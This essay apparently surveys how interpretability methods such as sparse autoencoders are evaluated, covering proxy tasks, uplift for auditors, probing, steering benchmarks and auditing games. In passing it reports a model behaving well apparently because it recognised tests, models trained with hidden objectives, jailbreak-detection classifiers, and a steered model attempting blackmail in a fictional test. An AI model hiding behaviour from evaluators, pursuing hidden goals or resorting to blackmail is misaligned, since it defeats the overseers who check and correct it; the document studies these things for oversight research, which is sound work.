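Topic models fall between clustering and SAEs. They represent each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. People name a topic the same way they name a latent, by looking at its strongest examples. The usual internal score is held-out likelihood, the probability the model assigns to documents it was not trained on.

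In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues tested whether this score tracks what people can understand. They trained three kinds of topic model on newspaper and Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics. Paid workers then saw a topic's five most probable words plus an intruder, a word that did not belong, and had to find the intruder. This is easy for "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow" and hard when the topic makes no sense. In one topic about politics, seven of the eight workers chose "taxis", which was one of the topic's own five words. The intruder test for SAE latents has the same form, with passages in place of words.

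The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, generally made the best predictions. It had the highest likelihood in three of the six comparisons, and in five it gave the best average rank to the words that actually appeared. Its largest lead in likelihood over latent Dirichlet allocation, a simpler model, was on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where the average log probability per word was −7.387 against −7.427, making the typical word about 4 per cent more probable. Yet workers found the intruder least often in the correlated topic model's topics, and they generally found it most often in topics from latent Dirichlet allocation.

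Chang and colleagues raise another possible explanation. The intruding word came from a different topic, and in the correlated model that topic might have been closely related to the one being tested, making the intruder harder to spot. The comparison also includes only three kinds of model. It shows that better prediction can go with less readable topics, but not how often this happens.

### One neuron, two labels

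External labels may not settle what a unit detects, because more than one label can fit it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor" in Spanish, where one neuron determines whether it chooses the masculine. Suppose that in the available texts every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" then fit the neuron equally well, so no score for agreement with labels on those texts can distinguish them. If the neuron detects doctors, the model is inferring gender from profession, which may be a harmful bias, but if it detects men, the model is only expressing a gender that the text already gives.

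More varied texts would solve this problem, but a unit can have two reasonable descriptions even when the data is rich. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for text about a password-cracking tool and for text about the Gospels, so it has two unrelated functions if we label neurons by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what it contributes to the output. By that standard it has one function, because it contributes the name "John" in both cases (the tool is called John the Ripper). Across the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

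The disagreement about neurons is therefore partly about labels. Cammarata says that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make the same point. The figure also depends on which prompts are used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) stresses that a main reason for studying networks is to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, so the choice of prompts matters.

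Metrics built on labels add another choice. Five of the six such metrics that Locatello and colleagues used tended to agree, but how closely depended on the dataset. As with the sixteen animals, several answers can be correct, and whoever supplies the labels decides which one scores well.

### Experiments on the network

The strongest objection to the comparison with clustering is that a network is a mechanism. Deleting a latent's contribution to an activation can change the network's next output, whereas deleting a group from a cloud of points affects nothing else. These effects don't depend on anyone's labels. If removing one direction stops a model from giving bad advice and removing another does not, the two directions differ regardless of the units or distance measure chosen.

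Joshi and colleagues illustrate the value of such experiments with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, *RAVEL* can distinguish SAEs that do equally well on probing, because it changes the network's activations and checks the resulting answers. Someone scoring a clustering has no comparable evidence.

Intervening on a model still leaves rival explanations. Suppose either of two neurons can make a model refuse a request. Switching on the first is sufficient to cause a refusal, but removing it changes nothing while the second still works. A researcher who tests only the first might report finding "the refusal mechanism" and miss the second neuron. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. Some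 of the gap may be due to loose wording, since they judged the strength of a claim by verbs such as "encodes". Lee and colleagues add that interventions often affect several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one.

A real causal effect can also be given a false explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Changing an activation in such a network does change its output, but this is not evidence that the network has learned a concept. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. An experiment on a latent needs the same kind of comparison, for instance with a random direction of equal length.

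There are also far too many causal facts for an auditor to use without selecting among them, since every direction in a network's activations has some effect, possibly zero, on every possible output. An experimenter has to decide which outputs to measure, on which prompts, and how large a change matters. Interventions therefore make external judgement much more reliable once someone has chosen a question, but that choice still depends on what the person wants to know.

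### Proxy tasks and rival explanations

One response is to judge a method only by what people can do with it, rather than by whether it finds the true features. Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued for this in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today and where success would make them more confident of progress towards their ultimate goal.

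The team's main example is its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 on the technique and improved reconstruction at a given level of sparsity, but did not learn what a lower but non-zero error meant for anyone using an SAE. It learned more by testing SAEs on tasks. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on a few latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda concludes that SAEs help people form hypotheses they did not expect, while simpler methods work better when the concept is already known.

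Joshi and colleagues reply that this view relies on what it tries to avoid, because success on a proxy supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. Their example is the SAE classifiers' failure on unfamiliar data. The training data had not determined which latents would keep working on other data, so good results on it were weak evidence that the classifiers would work elsewhere.

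One of the pragmatic view's successes shows what this demand involves. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0 per cent, apparently because the model recognised the tests. Researchers subtracted a vector associated with being tested from its activations, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The natural explanation is that the model no longer recognised the tests, but the change may instead have disrupted the model and made bad behaviour more likely in general. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help distinguish these explanations without requiring a theorem about unique features.

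The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The pragmatic side already requires that success on a proxy be informative, which rules out any proxy that a useless method could pass. They differ more on how to exclude the rivals. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state the conditions under which a result should generalise and then check them. This approach is appealing for rare or dangerous behaviour, where waiting for a failure is a poor option. But the conditions in the existing theorems are hard to check, and features as ordinary as a parent and child can violate them. For now, varied tests with good controls are usually more practical.

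Commenters on the DeepMind post raised a separate objection, that important discoveries often come from curiosity and have no foreseeable use. The pragmatic approach does allow open-ended exploration, but Nanda's team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for an objective task that confirms the finding.

How much it matters that several dictionaries fit equally well also depends on the job. Suppose a monitor flags harmful text using a weighted sum of all the latents, w · h. If another dictionary's latents are a reversible linear remix, g = Ah, then

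w · h = (wA⁻¹) · g

so the second dictionary supports exactly the same monitor with different weights. Joshi and colleagues accordingly suggest that classification can tolerate this kind of mixing, that steering a model's behaviour may need only the right group of latents, and that editing a particular piece of knowledge needs the right individual ones. An auditor who opens latents one at a time and trusts their names also depends on the individual latents, and for that use neither a low loss nor a successful monitor is sufficient evidence.

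## Usefulness for oversight as a criterion of its own

If the job determines which latents matter, researchers can also judge a method by how well people do the job with it. A method is useful in this sense if it gives uplift over a stated baseline, to a stated user, on a stated task:

uplift = user's score with the method − same user's score without it

The baseline is whatever the user could do without the method, such as testing the model with prompts. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) set a similar requirement, which they call relevance. They require an interpretation to be useful to specific people for a specific task, but they don't include a baseline.

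Researchers seldom measure usefulness this way. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models. According to the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 11 per cent included a study with users. The paper also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 per cent of whom said that explanations had helped them significantly. The same share said that they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Asking users whether a method helped is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they achieved with it.

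### Changing the baseline, the user or the task

Suppose the auditor has two days to find a hidden behaviour in a model. The figures below are invented. The first three rows give the share of audits that succeed, and the last gives the share of replies that the auditor judges correctly.

| Situation | Without the SAE | With the SAE | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can test prompts | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
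| The same person, who can also search the training data | 60% | 58% | −2 points |
| An AI agent that can test prompts | 65% | 60% | −5 points |
| The first person, checking replies for a behaviour already described | 95% | 93% | −2 points |

The SAE is the same in every row, but a report that it "helps auditors" would be true only of the first. In the second row, using the SAE takes time away from a faster method. In the third, the agent can already test thousands of prompts, and the descriptions of latents mislead it more often than they help. In the last, the auditor only has to read the replies.

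The choice between the auditor's two SAEs can change in the same way. SAE B may be better for watching for a concept on its list, even if SAE A is better for finding a behaviour that nobody listed. Whether the target can be named in advance matters more than any other difference between tasks, because only someone who can name the target can collect examples of it.

### Detecting a property known in advance

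Kantamneni and colleagues measured the uplift from an SAE for a hypothetical practitioner who wants to train a classifier on a network's activations. The practitioner tries five ordinary kinds of classifier, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and uses it on test data. The researchers then added classifiers built on 16 or 128 SAE latents to the options and repeated the procedure. The uplift is the change in test performance.

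With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner picked an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. An SAE classifier can do best on validation data partly by luck, so having it as an option does not always help.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help more when the data was poor, because a classifier given only a few meaningful latents has fewer misleading patterns to learn. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance under any of these conditions.

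SAE classifiers also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. Someone who relied on the description would not have expected this.

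The choice of baseline made a large difference. An earlier study had found a small advantage for SAE classifiers that used every token instead of only the last one. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which SAE classifiers beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. They then let the ordinary classifiers use every token too, and the share fell to 8.7 per cent. More than half of the apparent wins had come from using every token for the SAE classifiers but not for the baselines.

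A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected that the study used the same layer for every task. A few latents might capture a concept at one layer but not at another, and the wrong layer would hurt a classifier that uses 16 latents more than one that uses the whole activation. The objection is reasonable, particularly since the researchers chose the layer at which the ordinary classifiers did best. It would be fairer to choose the layer separately for each kind of classifier.

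In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect harmful intent in users' requests, a task closer to real monitoring. They trained classifiers on 4,046 requests, some of which contained jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The test set had 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen. Some requests looked harmful but were not, such as one that asked for synonyms of the words in a dangerous instruction.

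An ordinary linear classifier was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latent was much worse. An SAE classifier using about 20 latents could fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on the new requests. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear classifier trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on the new requests, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

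Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that such experiments do not test how well an SAE breaks down activations, since even a perfect SAE might not help classifiers that use few latents work better on unfamiliar data. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if they do this worse than a linear classifier. Both points are sound, because an SAE can be faithful to the network without being useful for this monitor.

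Marks would consider the test fairer if a person read the latents' descriptions and removed the misleading ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar on three datasets, using a language model instead of a person. On two, keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the SAE classifiers had lost by moving to that data. On the third, the classifier needed all eight latents.

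### Steering towards a chosen concept

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a particular concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering two Gemma models towards hundreds of concepts, and ways of detecting the same concepts in text. For steering, another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

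score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero. The table gives averages over two layers of each model.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
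| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it.

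Prompting is far better than the SAE at steering and needs no access to activations. The linear probe is much better than the SAE at detection but worse at steering, so a researcher who tested only one of these tasks could draw the wrong conclusion about the other. Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

AxBench takes its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents. These descriptions often focus on particular words and miss broader ideas, so using them does not necessarily favour SAEs. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs' low scores partly reflect bad descriptions.

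Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly reversed this result in *Steering LLMs?*. Using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users label their own posts with tags such as "baseball", they looked for latents that were active on posts with one tag and inactive on the rest. They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. On several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. Skipping the check for likely effect made little difference, so a latent's activity on labelled text was a better guide to steering here than in the original study.

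The result shows that some latents are good for steering, but it is less encouraging for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure chose the concepts as well as the latents and kept the pairs that matched best. The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because they took LoRA's score from the original study, which used different concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too.

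### Finding a behaviour that someone has hidden

To test whether a method helps auditors find an unknown behaviour, the organisers must know what the behaviour is. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors who haven't been told what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective.

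The successful teams had several techniques available, including SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and analysis of the training data. Their success therefore shows that such an audit is possible, but not how much the SAEs contributed. To measure that, the organisers would have needed comparable teams with the same access except for the SAEs.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Would This Change Your Answer?* how a tool that reads activations can help in these games. Training a model on a narrow behaviour tends to leave traces of it in unrelated conversations. An auditor can list the concepts that are active just before the model starts to answer and look for any unrelated to the prompt. This simple strategy works on models from the hidden-objective game, and the auditor doesn't need to guess what the objective might be.

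Marks later reported, however, that semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline for this game. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. This makes an SAE less valuable to an auditor inside the company, who may be able to search the data. An outside auditor who receives the model but not its training data cannot use that baseline, so an SAE may still be useful to them.

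Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by reading activations. If a behaviour arises in ordinary training and its cause is something in the prompt, the activations may contain no out-of-place concept to notice. Later tests, such as AuditBench, also use planted behaviours.

### Predicting the causes of natural behaviours

Karvonen, who also led the work on *SAEBench*, and his colleagues built CHIVE to test explanations of behaviours that nobody planted. It has four steps:

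1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an investigator model read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt in different ways, collect new responses each time, and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. Have a separate judge check whether these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

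In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently misled the model about what the code did.

CHIVE turns these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The measured change, not the investigator's explanation, determines whether a claim counts as true or false. A claim is true if the change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the test leaves out claims in between. The false claims are plausible because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing.

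A language model, the predictor, then reads the original conversation and a claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the baseline condition, it has only this text. In the other conditions, it can also call one of three tools up to five times. The first is an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The second is a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of an activation. The third is an SAE tool, which lists the 15 most active latents at each chosen token, with their descriptions.

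The table gives the AUC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool gave any predictor an uplift. The SAE made almost no difference to Opus and GPT-5.5 but made Gemini worse. The tools also gave no uplift in tests on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Neither more tool calls nor more tokens per call changed the result for Gemma, and an overnight search by another model for better prompts and settings did not help either.

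The tools did affect the predictions. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

A sensible description can mislead a predictor. In one case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had found that the name appeared nowhere else in the prompt and answered correctly.

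The descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues used a judge model to look for explicit statements that one caused the other, and it found them for three of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Vaguer supporting clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. The researchers ran this analysis only on the natural-language autoencoder, but an SAE returns separate concepts, so it is hard to see how its output could state a causal link either.

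### What read-only access leaves out

The predictors in CHIVE could read Gemma's activations but could not change them or edit the prompt. This rule was necessary because a predictor that could make the edit would not have to predict its effect. But it also excludes steering and other interventions, which provide interpretability's best causal evidence. A researcher who can experiment on the network as well as read its activations may do better than these predictors.

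The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them. Measuring uplift avoids part of this problem by comparing tools with a baseline instead of a perfect score, but it does not show how much better a tool could have done.

The test is also limited by its choice of behaviours. Each has a cause that a prompt edit can isolate, so anyone with access to the model could make the edit instead of using an interpretability tool. Interpretability is most needed where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test and did not say so. Karvonen and colleagues argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones.

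That inference is reasonable but not very strong. In CHIVE, the cause is usually visible in the conversation, so reading it is a good baseline. But an unspoken suspicion may leave no trace in the text, and then even an unreliable tool could reveal something that reading would miss. The result is a good reason to distrust a tool's explanation of a natural behaviour until someone has tested it, but it does not rule out that activations contain useful information about hidden reasoning.

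### Are SAEs better for discovery?

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the poor results for SAEs come from tasks in which the user supplies the concept, such as probing for harmful intent or steering a model to produce text about baseball. They argue that SAEs do better when the task is to find the concept. An "unknown" concept can still be familiar. For example, a researcher may understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

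They give several reasons for the difference. If the concept is known, the user has good alternatives. A classifier can work directly on the activation, which contains all the information that the latents do, and the user can prompt the model, since models already learn to follow prompts. For discovery, fewer methods can produce a long list of candidate concepts. Errors also matter less in discovery, because the researcher can check a suggestion by labelling the data directly and then no longer needs the latent. A monitor keeps relying on the latent, so if the latent misses a third of its cases, the monitor will continue to miss them.

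Their best example is a method for finding what makes people click on headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selects latents that predict clicks, and has a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the baselines, which were prompting a language model, using topic models, and leaving out the SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. But the task was to explain readers' behaviour, not a model's, and the researchers used click counts to choose which latents to examine. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to measure can't choose latents this way.

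In a related use that is closer to oversight, researchers have applied SAEs to the human ratings that developers use to train models, looking for features of a response that predict whether people prefer it. They found that raters often favoured toxic responses. A developer would want to know this before training on the ratings, but Peng and colleagues' description of the example doesn't compare SAEs with another method.

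Researchers have also used SAEs to find faults in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but whose activations conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models labelled 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from the original label in 25 per cent of cases. In another dataset, a latent for punctuation showed that AI-written texts usually ended with a full stop, while human texts often ended with a space. Smith and colleagues found similar formatting differences between their harmful and harmless requests.

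Kantamneni and colleagues later used logistic regression to find the same faults, which weakens the case for SAEs, but by then they knew what to look for. Smith and colleagues think they could probably have found their formatting problem without SAEs, given more time. In such cases SAEs may mainly save time, which neither study measured. A fair experiment would give different people the same faulty dataset, some with an SAE and some without, and record how long they took to find the fault.

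The CHIVE study challenges the discovery argument more directly. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked each model ten times for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least six times out of ten. A tool adds little if a language model can suggest the same idea from a short description.

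Four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. One case, in which a model chose a rhyming word before it began the second line of a couplet, also overlaps with Peng and colleagues' own evidence. Opus 4.1 gave the early choice of rhyme as its first guess in 2 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 7 of 10. Other researchers had published the finding in 2025, so Opus 4.5's training data may have included it.

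The challenge also applies only after someone has noticed a behaviour, because they must describe it to a language model. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses, which would make choosing among the guesses the harder part. In their main experiment, the tools didn't help with that choice. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be valuable for scanning large numbers of conversations for anything unusual, but their experiments don't test this use.

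An auditor could therefore use an SAE as a source of leads to check by other means. A full CHIVE investigation costs about two dollars, so testing a hundred leads would cost about two hundred. At that price, even a list with many false leads could be worthwhile if it included one the auditor would otherwise have missed. This check only works for behaviours that prompt edits can reveal. The auditor should also compare the SAE's leads with those from a language model that has read the same conversations. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, a reply to Marks groups SAEs with clustering algorithms as ways to make partial sense of data, and says it is still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that need less access to the model and no costly training.

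Marks puts only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value in finding problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in cases where people know what they are looking for but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might answer with what it believes is true or with what the user already believes. The two answers are the same whenever the user is right, so labelled examples from those conversations could not train a classifier to tell the two behaviours apart.

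Marks's example is SHIFT, the method behind the SCR metric. Researchers used it to correct a profession classifier that relied on gender, without any labels for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often, since a team willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating better data. In the example about beliefs, that would mean writing conversations in which the user is wrong. If the developers can write enough of them, an interpretability method would need to outperform an ordinary classifier trained on those conversations.

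## Which metrics predict usefulness

Researchers can't run a task trial for every SAE, so they need scores that are easy to compute and that predict trial results. To show that a score has this predictive validity, they would have to compare it with trial results for many SAEs.

### What a study would have to do

Suppose researchers train many SAEs, score each one on several metrics, and measure how much uplift each gives auditors. A metric predicts usefulness if SAEs that score higher on it also tend to give more uplift. The researchers would then need to test that relation on language models and hidden behaviours they hadn't used to find it, because anyone who tries enough metrics will find one that correlates with uplift by chance. With eight independent metrics unrelated to uplift, the chance that at least one passes a 5 per cent significance test is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent.

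A metric can also seem to predict uplift because both depend on L0. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many scores in *SAEBench* correlate strongly with sparsity. If a metric and the uplift each have a correlation of 0.7 with L0 and no other connection, they will still have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other. The partial correlation removes this effect:

r(m, u given L) = (r_mu − r_mL · r_uL) / √((1 − r_mL²)(1 − r_uL²))

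Here m is the metric, u is the uplift and L is L0. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0. The formula removes only linear effects of L0, and some metrics are highest at intermediate values of L0, so comparing SAEs with the same L0 is safer.

Metrics also overlap with each other. If two kinds of probing score rank the SAEs almost identically, the data cannot show which of them matters for usefulness. This is a problem for someone who plans to design SAEs that do well on one of the two, though not for someone who only wants a forecast. The relation between a metric and usefulness may differ between users, as uplift does, so pooling people with AI agents could hide a metric that predicts usefulness for only one of those groups.

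*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) scored methods on both their predictive accuracy and the quality of the resulting decisions, and the two rankings sometimes differed. For example, a monitor may separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1, and still fill a reviewer's limited time with the mildest violations. A study of monitoring should therefore measure how much harm reviewers prevent in a fixed amount of time, rather than rely on AUC as a proxy.

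### How many SAEs it would take

A standard approximation gives the number of SAEs needed to detect a correlation r:

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)², where artanh r = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. For r = 0.5, artanh r is 0.549 and n is about 29. For r = 0.3, artanh r is 0.310 and n is about 85.

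These sample sizes are minimums. If half the variation in measured uplift is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.5 × √0.5, or about 0.35, and the study needs about 60 SAEs instead of 29. Showing that one metric predicts better than another requires even more. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3 would take about 276 SAEs for each metric, though fewer if the researchers scored the same SAEs on both metrics and the metrics correlated with each other.

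The formula also assumes that the SAEs are independent. Thirty SAEs of one design, trained on one language model at slightly different L0 levels, may be equivalent to only three or four independent ones. Even the *SAEBench* collection covers only seven designs and two language models.

### Better descriptions and better steering

A search found no studies that relate SAE metrics to success in audits or monitoring. The closest study concerns steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six L0 levels on each of three language models. They gave every SAE an autointerp score and used AxBench's method to measure how well 100 of its latents steered the model.

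Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.30 over all 90 SAEs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.30 means that the SAE with the better descriptions was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Part of this relation seems to come from L0. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0, tau averaged 0.17 and the confidence interval included zero.

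| L0 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row contains only 15 SAEs and mixes three language models, so the individual values are rough. Still, autointerp looks more informative for very sparse SAEs than for dense ones. Its values also varied by SAE design, from −0.20 for Gated SAEs to 0.42 for JumpReLU SAEs.

Some of the relation may come from how the test is designed. The steering score depends on whether the model's answer contains the concept in the latent's description, so a wrong description can lower both scores. The relation could be weaker for an auditor who uses latents in some other way.

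Wang and colleagues also report that the relation disappears (tau = −0.07) among latents chosen for their effect on the output. But for this result they instead measured the percentage by which choosing latents improved each SAE's steering score, and an SAE that starts with a low score can easily improve by a large percentage. The result therefore does not show that SAEs with better descriptions lose their advantage once the user has picked good latents.

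### Which latents will steer

A score for a whole SAE averages over thousands of latents, but a user often needs only one latent. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs that a particular latent will change the model's behaviour.

What activates a latent is often a poor predictor of how useful it is for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds, across several tasks and steering methods, that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering towards it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead uses an output score, which measures whether amplifying a latent makes the expected words more likely. Discarding latents with low output scores improved steering more than discarding the same number at random.

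Wang and colleagues proposed a similar check, which measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, the average steering score was 0.13 without selection, 0.23 with the output score and 0.33 with their check. However, they tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the group that steered best, so some of the gain comes from selecting on the steering score itself. In Jørgensen and Hansen's experiments with forum tags, checking latents for their likely effect made little difference, so the value of such checks may depend on how well the activations already match the concept.

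These checks require running the model, but Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how easily a latent can steer the model using only the SAE's weights. They measured how strongly they had to push each latent to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points, and compared this with the latent's average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents that were more similar to their neighbours tended to need a weaker push. The rank correlation was between −0.29 and −0.55 in four tests on Gemma models and about −0.2 on a Llama model, but it vanished near the final layers of the smaller Gemma model.

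Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing a latent in a crowded region also pushes its neighbours, some of which promote refusal too. If so, the latents that are easiest to steer with may also be the least specific. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so their experiments don't settle this.

*Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, Anthropic, May 2026) uses a latent's connections to later layers to predict whether it will steer the model. The paper starts with two latents that both respond to the word "green". They come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that models how latents in one layer feed later ones. Suppressing one of them changes the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other doesn't change that answer. The second latent feeds later latents for colour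 codes such as 00FF00, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five latents that looked alike but of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out, and scored its ranking as

normalised rank = (rank of the right latent − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

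A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Passages that activate it | 0.457 |
| Passages, and words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Passages, and later latents it feeds | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The right latent's average position in a group of five improves from 2.8 in the first row to 2.4 in the last. The gain is small and comes from only ten groups, which the researchers chose because the usual descriptions did not separate the candidates.

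Goel and colleagues also give an example from an audit in which several latents seemed to concern desperation. Only one of them fed into later latents about acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Steering with that latent led Claude Haiku 4.5 to attempt blackmail in a fictional test, and steering with the others did not. An auditor with time to monitor only one of them would therefore choose that latent.

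### AuditBench

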